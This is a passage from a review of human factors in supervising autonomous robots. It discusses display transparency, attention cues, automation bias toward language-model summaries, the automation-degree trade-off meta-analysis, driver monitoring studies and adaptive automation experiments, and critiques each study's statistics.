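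Twelve seconds would be more time than some robot interventions allow. In the earlier example of a stuck robot, the supervisor had only ten of the 30 seconds left after noticing the problem and reorienting.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 professional ship navigators interpreted the decisions of an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, and it kept complex traffic from impairing their understanding of the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to grasp the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasons. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is critical.

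The tasks differed, which may explain why the students decided faster while the navigators took longer. Students who did not rely on the aid had to compare the vehicles themselves, so its graphs could save them a calculation. The navigators had to interpret the system, so each added piece of reasoning gave them more to read. Their comprehension time rose while their workload ratings stayed the same, so the ratings alone would have missed the delay. For a robot that needs help within seconds, a designer might show the problem and the proposed action first and keep the full reasoning one click away.

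Some explanation can come before the mission. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in advance which features a decision aid took into account in a simulated ship encounter. People followed the aid more often and performed better. Such instructions take no time during an emergency, but they can only describe how the aid works in general, not what it has overlooked in a particular case.

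### Directing attention to the right place

An explanation doesn't help an operator who is looking at another robot. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, aircraft spent most of their wait time with problems that nobody had noticed, so a good alert might save more time than a good explanation.

Touch can direct attention without adding to what the operator has to see. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from, or both. On a standard questionnaire, they rated their situation awareness at 16.0 with cameras alone and 21.5 with both when monitoring the drone, and at 21.3 and 25.5 when monitoring the car. Workload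 did not differ significantly between the displays, but the study had too few people to rule out a small increase.

The awareness scores are weak evidence of what people knew. With the screens off and only the vest to guide them, people still rated their awareness of the drone's situation at 21.5, higher than when they could see it. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on this questionnaire followed operators' confidence more closely than their knowledge. The simulator also always had the correct hazard locations, so nobody had to deal with a false or missing vibration, and people had unlimited time to respond. The experiment therefore shows that a vibrating vest makes people feel better informed with little extra effort, but not that they would intervene sooner or more accurately.

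In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) timed people's responses. Their participants searched a mock disaster area with a robot that could follow a planned route or be steered directly. They also had to keep judging whether pairs of shapes were identical or mirror images. In one of two five-minute missions, the screen showed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser sensor, and a warning sounded when a score rose.

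With the scores, the 14 people in the analysis reported less workload and were quicker to switch between autonomy and steering when the situation changed. They did not find significantly more victims or do better with the shapes. Each area contained only two victims, so there was little room for a difference. Ruan and colleagues also tested 12 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. With the strictest common correction, none of the differences would be significant, not even the one in workload (p = 0.007).

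The scores came with a sound, so the experiment cannot separate the value of a summary from that of an alarm. The alarm delayed some participants, who waited for the three-second sound to end before they switched.

Directing attention too forcefully can also make operators less aware of the overall situation. In early versions of *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality display for supervising drones, the view automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. This made it quicker to take control, but pilots reported that they lost track of the rest of the mission. The developers replaced the automatic zoom and tracking with a gentler movement and a marker above the drone.

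### One view of the whole team

Operators who work with separate maps, camera feeds and status lists have to combine them in their heads. *HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) combines them in a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The operator sees the robots move on a miniature map, with their camera pictures and laser scans attached.

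Ten people used this display to search a corridor and its side rooms for five markers with two real robots. Another ten steered the same robots with joysticks and switched between their cameras. The map group finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, and the joystick group in 11 minutes 17 seconds. The map group tended to send the robots to different areas, while the joystick group often worked with one robot at a time.

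Average workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. With the map, people rated frustration lower (1.6 versus 2.5) and mental demand higher (3.1 versus 2.5). Adekoya and colleagues report the difference in frustration as significant (p = 0.04), but their published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.09. People were working differently and getting more done, but the overall workload score did not reflect this.

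However, the groups differed in more than their displays. The map group could also send a robot to a chosen point and let it drive there, while the joystick group had to steer. A person who is steering can hardly run two searches at once with any display. The map group also had 18 minutes of training, compared with seven for the joystick group. Autonomy may explain more of the faster search than the integrated view does.

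FleetScape, an interface for supervising drones, combines a three-dimensional model of the site, a fixed overview and a compact list of alerts, with the same colours and symbols in each. The first design put everything on the model, but pilots also needed the other two views. Six professional pilots used the final version to supervise up to 15 drones. They stayed aware of the mission with five to ten drones, but with more than ten they stopped following the fleet as a whole and reacted to problems as they arose. The study varied the number of drones but not the display, so it cannot show how many drones the same pilots could have followed on ordinary screens.

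*Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017) offers a fairer test of the display itself, because no participant controlled a robot. Twenty-four people watched recorded missions in which two drones put out fires and followed intruders. Each person used a conventional screen for one mission and a virtual reality headset for another. In virtual reality they could move around a full-size model of the scene, with each drone's battery level and current task displayed beside it. They reported significantly less workload with the headset than with the screen, and correctly answered more of the questions about the situation that the experimenters asked when they paused the mission.

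Participants had ten seconds' warning before the first pause, so they could look around for what they might need. The score therefore probably reflects how quickly they could gather information as well as what they already knew. An operator returning to a neglected robot has to make a similar effort to build situation awareness. But the participants had only two drones to watch and no decisions to make, so they could give the scene their full attention.

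### Predicting what comes next

Half of Roldán and colleagues' displays were also predictive. Neural networks trained on the judgements of an operator who had watched earlier missions estimated how relevant each drone was to the mission and how much danger it was in. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more relevant drone, and smoke surrounded any drone at risk. On the conventional screen, the software selected the more relevant drone automatically and showed an alert if the risk was high.

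These additions had no significant effect on workload or awareness. On the conventional screen, the averages were slightly worse with them, and some people complained of too much information. Roldán and colleagues think operators needed training to interpret the cues. Only a few people used each combination of displays, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The networks mostly estimated what mattered at that moment, which is closer to directing attention than to forecasting.

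A real forecast can also distract operators, as the warnings of busy periods did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Predictions may work better when they concern one specific choice. The fuller display in the vehicle task gave this kind of prediction by showing how rain or traffic would change each vehicle's figures, but it did not help people catch the aid's mistakes.

### Summaries written by language models

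Language models can turn a robot's sensor readings into a short message, so the operator does not have to interpret the readings. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested this with an online game in which people or language models wrote a robot's requests for help and other people acted on them. In all four tasks, newcomers succeeded more often with the models' requests than with those written by people. Experts still did better than newcomers with either kind of request. A clear request can apparently make up for some, but not all, of a newcomer's missing knowledge of the robot.

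A message's phrasing probably matters less than how busy the operator is when it arrives. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), 32 people monitored a street while a simulated robot searched a building and sent them messages in a directive or a more tactful style. The amount of work affected their performance more than the message style did.

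Language models might also help designers learn what operators overlook. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to summarise what draws a person's attention while they watch six recorded views from two robots. The tool's developers did not systematically evaluate how accurate these summaries are, so designers cannot yet rely on them to decide what a display should leave out.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. It also cites a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people under cognitive load are especially likely to accept automated advice without checking it. The overloaded supervisors who would benefit most from a summary are therefore also the least likely to check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office-type work in which fluent help made people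 feel they understood a subject well when they had learned very little.

### When a summary helps and when it replaces checking

An operator who follows every summary without checking it can be no more reliable than the summaries, but may still be more reliable than one working from raw data. Suppose an operator working from raw data diagnoses a stuck robot correctly and in time in 80% of cases, and a summary gives the right diagnosis in 95%. If following the summary always leaves enough time to act, an operator who never checks it will still have the right diagnosis in time in 95% of cases.

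If conditions change and dust reduces the summary's accuracy to 60%, a supervisor who follows it blindly is right 60% of the time, which is worse than having no summary. Workload ratings would not reveal this, because agreeing is just as easy when the summary is wrong. Such a supervisor also adds nothing, since software could carry out the recommended action alone, and a person makes control more reliable only by catching some of the software's mistakes.

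Whether people catch the aid's mistakes depends partly on how hard they are to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. In the vehicle task, checking meant comparing three graphs with a map. When the aid had missed a condition on the route, the only sign on the graph was a missing symbol, which people could notice only if they knew it should be there. Explanations of a machine's reasoning have the same weakness, because they leave out whatever the machine missed.

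A display can make a robot's status summary easier to check by showing independent evidence next to it. Suppose the summary is "Robot 2 has stopped and is waiting for a radio link", but the robot has caught a leg on rubble. A supervisor who reads only the summary will leave the robot alone. If the display also shows a strong radio signal and a tilt of 25 degrees, the supervisor can see the contradiction in a second or two. The evidence has to come from the sensors, because evidence from the model that wrote the summary may repeat the mistake.

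*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes people who follow a system without checking readily available contrary evidence from people who know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Placing the tilt reading beside the summary would help operators who would not have looked for it. Operators who see the reading and still defer to the summary need training or experience of the system's failures instead.

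A yes-or-no question, like the one a remote agent received in the Austin school-bus case, lets the operator answer without working out the situation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Deciding first takes longer, so it suits only robots that can safely wait.

The experiments only partly support the claim that control is more reliable when it takes less effort. Clearer displays often made people more likely to accept good advice, and sometimes quicker to do so. There is much less evidence that clearer displays help people catch a machine's mistakes, and none of the multi-robot interface studies tested this by giving operators a wrong summary of a robot's problem and timing how long they took to correct it.

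## What happens to the operator when automation fails

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of process plants and aircraft therefore spend most of their time watching a machine handle ordinary situations, but have to step in when something happens that its designers did not know how to automate. A supervisor whose robots drive themselves until one gets stuck is in much the same position.

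When automation fails, the operator may be out of practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the process starts to swing, such an operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

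Operators' knowledge of how to diagnose a fault also fades, and they develop it mainly by using it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants depended on these manual skills, which later generations of operators would not have. Similarly, someone hired to supervise self-driving robots may never have steered one for long.

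Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation immediately has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

### How an operator loses track

People who no longer control a system themselves lose track of it and then struggle to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. It starts when the operator has less to do. A person steering a robot learns from how it responds to each command and can notice a slipping wheel this way, while someone who only watches has to look for the same problem deliberately.

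People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

As hours pass without a problem, operators trust the automation more and check it less often, which is sensible as long as it keeps working. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. A robot with a dragging wheel could keep correcting its course and appear to drive normally until it can no longer compensate. The operator would then discover the problem late, with little time to solve it.

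Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. An operator can handle the failure if the process can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If the process becomes dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic. For failures that develop at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time with a response practised until it needs little thought. They could keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by practising on a simulator, although simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Because the most successful automation rarely needs help, it may require the most spending on training.

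### Combining 18 experiments

Bainbridge's argument predicts that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two others had tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

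The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does for the person. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation can rise when the machine does more within one stage or takes on a later one. A robot that marks possible obstacles on a map has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses a route around them.

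The analysis had four steps:

1. In each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom.
2. They ranked the same conditions by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Two conditions counted as tied unless they differed significantly.
3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau.
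4. They averaged the correlations across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

Without ties, Kendall's tau compares every possible pair of conditions:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Three conditions make three pairs. If performance improves with each increase in automation, all three pairs show an improvement and tau is 1. If two pairs show an improvement and one shows a decline, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or .33. If performance declines with each increase, tau is −1.

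| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | < .001 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | .29 | .042 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

"Return to manual control" here means doing the automation's job by hand after it breaks down completely. As automation increased, people generally did better before the breakdown and worse after it.

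These correlations describe how consistently an outcome rises or falls, but not by how much. Ignoring ties, a tau of .51 means about three pairs show an improvement for every one that shows a decline, and a tau of −.34 means about two pairs show a decline for every one that shows an improvement. The decline could be half a second or half a minute. Treating non-significant differences as ties also means a small experiment can count as showing no effect only because it had too few participants.

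The fall in awareness only just met the usual threshold of .05, and the fall in workload only just missed it, so the two findings are about equally uncertain. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave only the improvement in routine performance significant. The workload results also varied, with workload falling as automation increased in six experiments, not changing in four, and rising sharply in two.

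Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how harmful mistakes are. Suppose a less automated robot team gets the right result in 95% of routine cases and 80% of cases where the automation fails, while a more automated team does so in 99% and 50%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the more automated team is better as long as the automation fails in less than about 12% of cases. If a mistake during a failure is ten times as harmful as a routine one, the limit drops to about 1.3%. The meta-analysis cannot provide such percentages because its correlations do not measure the size of the effects.

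### Analysing information or choosing the action

Onnasch, Wickens and their co-authors also proposed that automation becomes riskier when the machine chooses the action, rather than only gathering and analysing information for a person to act on. Software for a stuck robot would cross this boundary if it not only reported a leg caught on rubble but also decided to reverse the robot by two metres.

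In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the correlation was .68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are told. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, and still knows it when the automation stops.

The figure of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is a plausible design rule, but other groups need to test it.

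In the experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the automation controlled the release of weapons. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision than under full automation. This suggests that making the decision kept them more alert, but it does not show how they would have coped if the automation had failed.

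The meta-analysis gives less support to the popular advice to choose a medium degree of automation. It concludes that every increase in automation seems to add some risk along with its benefits. It recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

Better displays might reduce the harm, and slides on automation published by NASA recommend transparency because it supports situation awareness. The meta-analysis found no sign that display type made a difference, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. Transparency can also make people more likely to accept a machine's advice, as it did for the students choosing between vehicles, so it may not keep an operator checking that advice.

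### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four had recruited anyone else. These four tested air traffic controllers, airline pilots and, in two cases, military personnel who supervised simulated drones. More automation helped the pilots with routine work, but it made no significant difference to any outcome for the controllers, including their performance after the automation failed.

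The two drone experiments in the meta-analysis are the closest to robot supervision, but neither contributed a result on the return to manual control. The meta-analysis therefore has no direct evidence on how well a robot supervisor takes over after a breakdown. The drone results on routine performance come from small samples. In one experiment, with six participants, performance was worse with more automation. In the other, by Cummings and Mitchell, more automation made no significant difference, but there were only three people for each level of support.

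Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested the trade-off in realistic work in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor performance during a failure changed significantly.

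In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer support itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. In the simulator, the support kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. Support for handling faults should help people in that situation.

This is a reasonable objection to the nuclear experiment as a test of the theory, but both kinds of failure matter for robots. If a robot's leg gets caught while its software still works, the software may help the supervisor understand and solve the problem. If the navigation software crashes, the supervisor has to steer without it. More automation could easily help in the first case and do harm in the second, so a designer needs to test both.

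Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the predicted trade-off, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

Eight crews are also too few to show that there was no effect. With so few, a simple comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which is very large. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews probably expected trouble after the first one. An operator who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks would be less prepared.

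*The Harder They Fall* (2020) answers these criticisms and maintains that the trade-off has little support in complex work. *Impact of Automation*, another study of complex work, by Balfe and colleagues, doesn't fit either position neatly. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and people's performance varied least at the highest level of automation. But the automation was still working during these disruptions, which is different from having to cope without it.

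The evidence for this trade-off is strongest for students who suddenly lose a tool they have come to rely on. Professionals' training and knowledge of the system may protect them better. The nuclear study offers some support for this, but it is too small to justify designing a robot fleet on that assumption.

### What drivers do when the car steers itself

Far more people supervise automated cars than robots, and researchers have studied these drivers in more detail. With partial automation, the car controls its speed and steering while the driver watches the road, ready to intervene. With conditional automation, the next level, the driver does not have to watch the road all the time but must take over when the car signals.

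Studies of conditional automation often measure takeover time, which is how long drivers need to resume control. Meta-analyses by Weaver and DeLucia (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined these takeovers. Each extra second matters because a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in that time. But a fast takeover can still be unsafe, since a driver may grab the wheel quickly and steer into the next lane without knowing that another car is there.

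*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 articles on partial automation, with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. Each compared driving by hand with supervising a car that drove itself.

When questionnaires, reaction times and physiological measures were combined, supervising the car was no less demanding than driving it. The average difference in workload was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so any general reduction is likely to be small. On questionnaires alone, drivers reported slightly less workload with automation, but the difference was not significant.

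When drivers had a second task, whether they were driving or supervising, they rated driving by hand as 0.58 standard deviations more demanding than supervising the automation. Without a second task, the difference was only 0.06. A robot supervisor nearly always has another task, so automation may well make the work feel easier, but that does not mean the attention it frees is still available for the robot.

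In the driving studies, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things when automation was on, by about half a standard deviation overall. Some of these glances were at the instrument panel, where drivers may have been checking the automation. But drivers also looked more at things that were neither on the road nor on the panel, by 0.40 standard deviations.

The evidence that drivers took up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The increase was large in simulators (0.76 standard deviations) but came from only three groups of participants. On real roads it was 0.11 and not significant. People may take fewer risks in real traffic, or when a researcher is in the car, as in most of the road studies. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, in the data on other activities and workload but not in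 the data on where drivers looked.

Experience may make the problem worse. In one of the road studies, only drivers who already knew the automation found supervising it less demanding than driving. In others, experienced users spent more time on other tasks when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi suggest that experienced drivers look for something else to do because they find supervision undemanding. If so, a test with newcomers could make a system look safer than it will be after a year of use.

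In three studies, drivers' reactions to a probe slowed more over the course of a drive when the automation was on. A short trial would have missed this, whether overload or underload caused it.

### From one car to several robots

Some of these results from driving are hard to apply to robot supervisors. A driver sees the road and feels the car brake or swerve, while a supervisor knows only what the robot's sensors pick up and the network delivers. Most drivers also still drive by hand regularly, so their skills have less time to fade.

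Takeover times from driving studies are therefore a poor guide to how long a supervisor would need, because they leave out much of the delay. A driver who gets a warning already knows which vehicle has the problem and has the controls within reach. A supervisor may have to notice the request and work out what has happened to the robot. In the earlier example of a stuck robot, these two steps took 20 of the 29 seconds.

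A driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the only vehicle they are responsible for, but a supervisor with four robots has to look away from three of them to help the fourth. Looking away is a problem only if the supervisor doesn't return to each robot before its neglect time runs out. A design that forced people to keep watching every robot would defeat the purpose of making the robots autonomous.

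Many robots, unlike cars on a motorway, can stop safely and wait for help, so their designers can choose whether a failure is fast or slow in Bainbridge's sense. A robot that cannot wait, because it is flying or blocking a road, may need to respond automatically for the first few seconds before the supervisor takes over.

The shift of attention seems the result most likely to carry over from driving to robots. People watch a machine less when they no longer have to control it continuously, whether or not they find the job easier. But nobody can estimate the size of the effect for robots from the driving data, because a supervisor's attention may go to another robot that needs it rather than to a phone.

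### Is low workload a good sign?

The 2014 meta-analysis gives some reason to suspect that when autonomy lowers an operator's workload rating, the operator has stopped following the robots. Four of the 18 experiments measured both workload and situation awareness and found that workload fell as automation increased. Awareness also fell in three of those four. In the experiment where workload fell most consistently, awareness did too.

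Four experiments are too few to establish a rule, and lower workload does not have to reduce awareness. Roldán and colleagues' virtual reality display lowered workload and improved awareness without taking over any of the work. A low workload rating is most worrying when it is low because automation has taken over the decisions, since the operator then has less reason to keep up with what is happening.

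In the driving studies, drivers' workload ratings hardly changed on average, but the drivers looked away from the road more, so a company that monitored only workload would have missed the problem. Robots that adjust their help to the operator's measured load have the same weakness, because an operator who has lost track of the situation may look as relaxed as one who has everything under control.

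Low perceived workload does not by itself show that a system is safe, and after an increase in automation it is a reason to test how operators respond when the automation fails. The most direct test is to make the automation fail without warning, in a simulator or with a robot that can safely stop, and time how long the operator takes to give a correct instruction. The failure should follow a long quiet period, and the test should include people who have used the system for months, because newcomers may still be watching it closely.

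## Experiments with robots that adapt to the operator's workload

Adaptive automation changes its behaviour according to the operator's measured state or the task's demands. A robot might navigate by itself while its operator is busy with another robot, and leave more decisions to the operator in quiet periods. In principle, operators would get help when overloaded and stay involved the rest of the time, which would avoid some of the problems of automation that is always on.

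Researchers have proposed adaptive systems far more often than they have tested them. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) shortlisted 133 papers from ten years of aviation research, but only 13 had put adaptive automation to use. Most of the others were literature reviews or design proposals.

### How the loop works

An adaptive robot needs a feedback loop with four steps:

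1. Sensors or software record signs of workload, such as pupil size or missed alerts.
2. Software turns these signs into an estimate of workload.
3. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software changes what the robot does.
4. The software measures again to check whether the change helped.

Even with a good estimate of the operator's workload, a robot still has to choose how to adapt. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) proposes a way to estimate assembly workers' workload from video and treats the robot's response as a separate problem. A slower handover might help a worker who hesitates when the robot passes them a part, while simpler instructions might help more if the worker keeps switching their attention back and forth. A single workload score would not distinguish between these cases.

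### Who triggers the change

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) distinguishes "adaptable" automation, where the operator decides when to change it, from "adaptive" automation, where the system decides. Operators who make the change know it has happened, but they have to decide when they have the least attention to spare. Letting the system decide removes that task but may surprise the operator. For example, a supervisor who looks back at a robot and finds it on a different route has to work out why, which adds to the effort of building situation awareness.

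A system can base changes in its level of autonomy on critical events, the operator's performance, physiological measures, a model that predicts when operators will struggle, or a mixture of these. A rule such as "give more autonomy when two robots stop at once" needs no sensors on the operator, but it doesn't account for how well the operator is coping. Performance reflects this, but Parasuraman and colleagues warn that it can take tens of seconds to many minutes to measure. Physiological signals could be faster, though in 2007 nobody had shown they were reliable enough for rough field conditions.

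### False alarms, delay and constant switching

False alarms can outnumber correct ones if overload is rare. Suppose software checks an operator 100 times, and the operator is overloaded during ten of those checks. If the software detects 80% of the overloads and wrongly reports overload in 20% of the other checks, it produces eight correct alarms and 18 false ones. If the robot changed its behavior after every alarm, more than two thirds of those changes would be unnecessary.

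A designer could require three high readings in a row before the robot helps, although this would delay the help. If errors were independent, the chance of three false readings in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the chance of detecting an overload that lasted for three checks would also fall, from 80% for a single reading to 51%. In practice, successive readings often share much of the same data, so errors tend to repeat and the rule prevents fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

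Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, warn that frequent switching can create a "yo-yo effect" that raises workload. Their software estimates workload every five seconds and acts on it only after three matching estimates. It also predicts the operator's performance on a scale from 0 to 1, taking over tasks if the prediction falls below 0.70 and handing them back only if it rises above 0.85. The gap between the two thresholds prevents an operator whose predicted performance hovers around 0.70 from repeatedly losing and regaining the same task.

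### The Tufts experiment

In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues describe an experiment at Tufts University in which pairs of people worked with two robots on a simulated space station. The participants sat in separate rooms and wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes.

Light affects pupil size much more than mental effort does, so the software first measured how each person's pupils responded to light. The headset showed a black screen that turned white in 18 steps, and the software fitted a curve to predict pupil size at each brightness. During the task, it subtracted this prediction from the measured size. It then smoothed the remainder, squared it and smoothed it again to make large, sustained changes stand out.

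Each person also had their own threshold, based on a five-minute practice session in which the work became steadily more demanding:

threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the squared and smoothed signal. Every 30 seconds, the software reported high workload if the highest value was above the threshold. If either person's workload was high, the robots switched to adaptive mode for the next 30 seconds.

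The pairs had two jobs. One was to mark rock formations on a map as a rover reported them, which they did without the robots. The other was to repair damaged power tubes in the station's three wings, which had 24 tubes each. A person had to switch off the damaged tube, a robot had to repair it, and a person had to switch it back on. Tubes left too long broke permanently.

The ordinary robots patrolled the wings and announced which wing had a damaged tube, but not which tube. People could ask for the tube's number or send a robot to repair it. In adaptive mode, a robot that found a damaged tube also announced the tube's number, waited beside the tube and reminded people that the robot was ready. While it waited, it could not discover damage elsewhere.

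Each pair completed one ten-minute trial with ordinary robots and one with adaptive robots, in varying order. Each trial included 24 repair jobs and 45 formations to mark, and the pace increased as it went on. Of the 24 pairs, Aygun and colleagues excluded eight because of technical problems and three because the workload measure never triggered adaptive mode. The table shows the averages for the remaining 13.

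| Result per trial | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Station health at the end | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Formations marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Formations missed | 28.0 | 24.1 |

The differences in repairs, breakages and station health were significant (p < 0.01), while those on the map task were not. Even with adaptive robots, the pairs completed only about a third of the repairs.

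Practice does not explain the gain. Pairs repaired about 2.9 more tubes in their second trial than in their first, but the published figures imply that eight of the 13 pairs had the adaptive robots first, so practice worked slightly against the adaptive robots. After adjusting for order, Aygun and colleagues estimate the gain at 4.7 repairs, compared with 4.1 in the unadjusted averages.

### Better timing or better information?

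The adaptive robots differed from the ordinary ones in both what they told people and when they helped. A person who hears "Beta, left four" can go straight to the damaged tube, whereas one who hears only that there is damage in the Beta wing has to search 24 tubes or ask a robot. The more specific message saves effort whether or not the person is overloaded. Aygun and colleagues report that some people with ordinary robots never found out which tubes were damaged, or forgot about them. A robot could solve the first problem by naming the tube and help with the second by giving a reminder, without measuring the person's pupils.

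The robots spent 80% of their time in adaptive mode, so the workload measure also did little to limit when they helped. One reason is that a single peak from either person could trigger this mode. If the two people's readings were independent and equally likely to be high, each would have to cross their threshold in only about 55% of the checks to produce that 80%. Squaring the signal may have added false alarms, since a pupil much smaller than predicted gives the same value as one larger by the same amount.

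Aygun and colleagues argue that robots that were always in adaptive mode would have done worse, because they would have stayed beside one tube while others broke unnoticed. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their robots were already in that mode almost all the time. The argument also applies only to waiting beside a tube, since a patrolling robot could announce the tube's number and move on, which would take almost no time.

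The average gain of 4.1 repairs excludes the three pairs who never triggered adaptive mode, so it somewhat overstates the system's benefit across all operators. If those pairs had done equally well in both trials, the average gain across all 16 pairs would have been 3.3 repairs. That would still be large, but a company installing such a system also has to account for the operators it doesn't help.

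The experiment is good evidence that specific, persistent help from a robot can improve a team's work. It is much weaker evidence that measuring workload helps, since better information could account for most or all of the gain. It also does not show that the robots made the work less demanding, because Aygun and colleagues do not report whether workload differed between the two trials.

### Matching the help to the kind of load

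The Tufts robots could help in only one way. Jamison Heard and colleagues tested an architecture that Heard developed at Vanderbilt University. It estimates five kinds of workload: cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech. Suppose an operator is reporting urgent information aloud while an alarm sounds. A system that measured only mental effort might give the robot more autonomy, but showing the alarm on a screen would directly address the operator's real problem, which is having to speak and listen at once.

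The software estimates each kind of workload with a separate neural network, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Another network uses the last three sets of estimates to predict performance a minute ahead. If it predicts poor performance, or if the last three estimates show overload, the software takes over the tasks that the person is not working on. It also chooses whether to present alerts by sight or sound. If the person is talking or the room is noisy, it delays a sound alert for five seconds, then uses a visual alert if the talking or noise continues.

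Heard and colleagues tested an adaptive system in a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. People had to keep a marker on target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls, walking between separate screens to do so. Over 52.5 minutes, the workload shifted several times between too low, normal and too high. This tests adaptation better than work that only gets harder, because the system also has to detect when to give tasks back.

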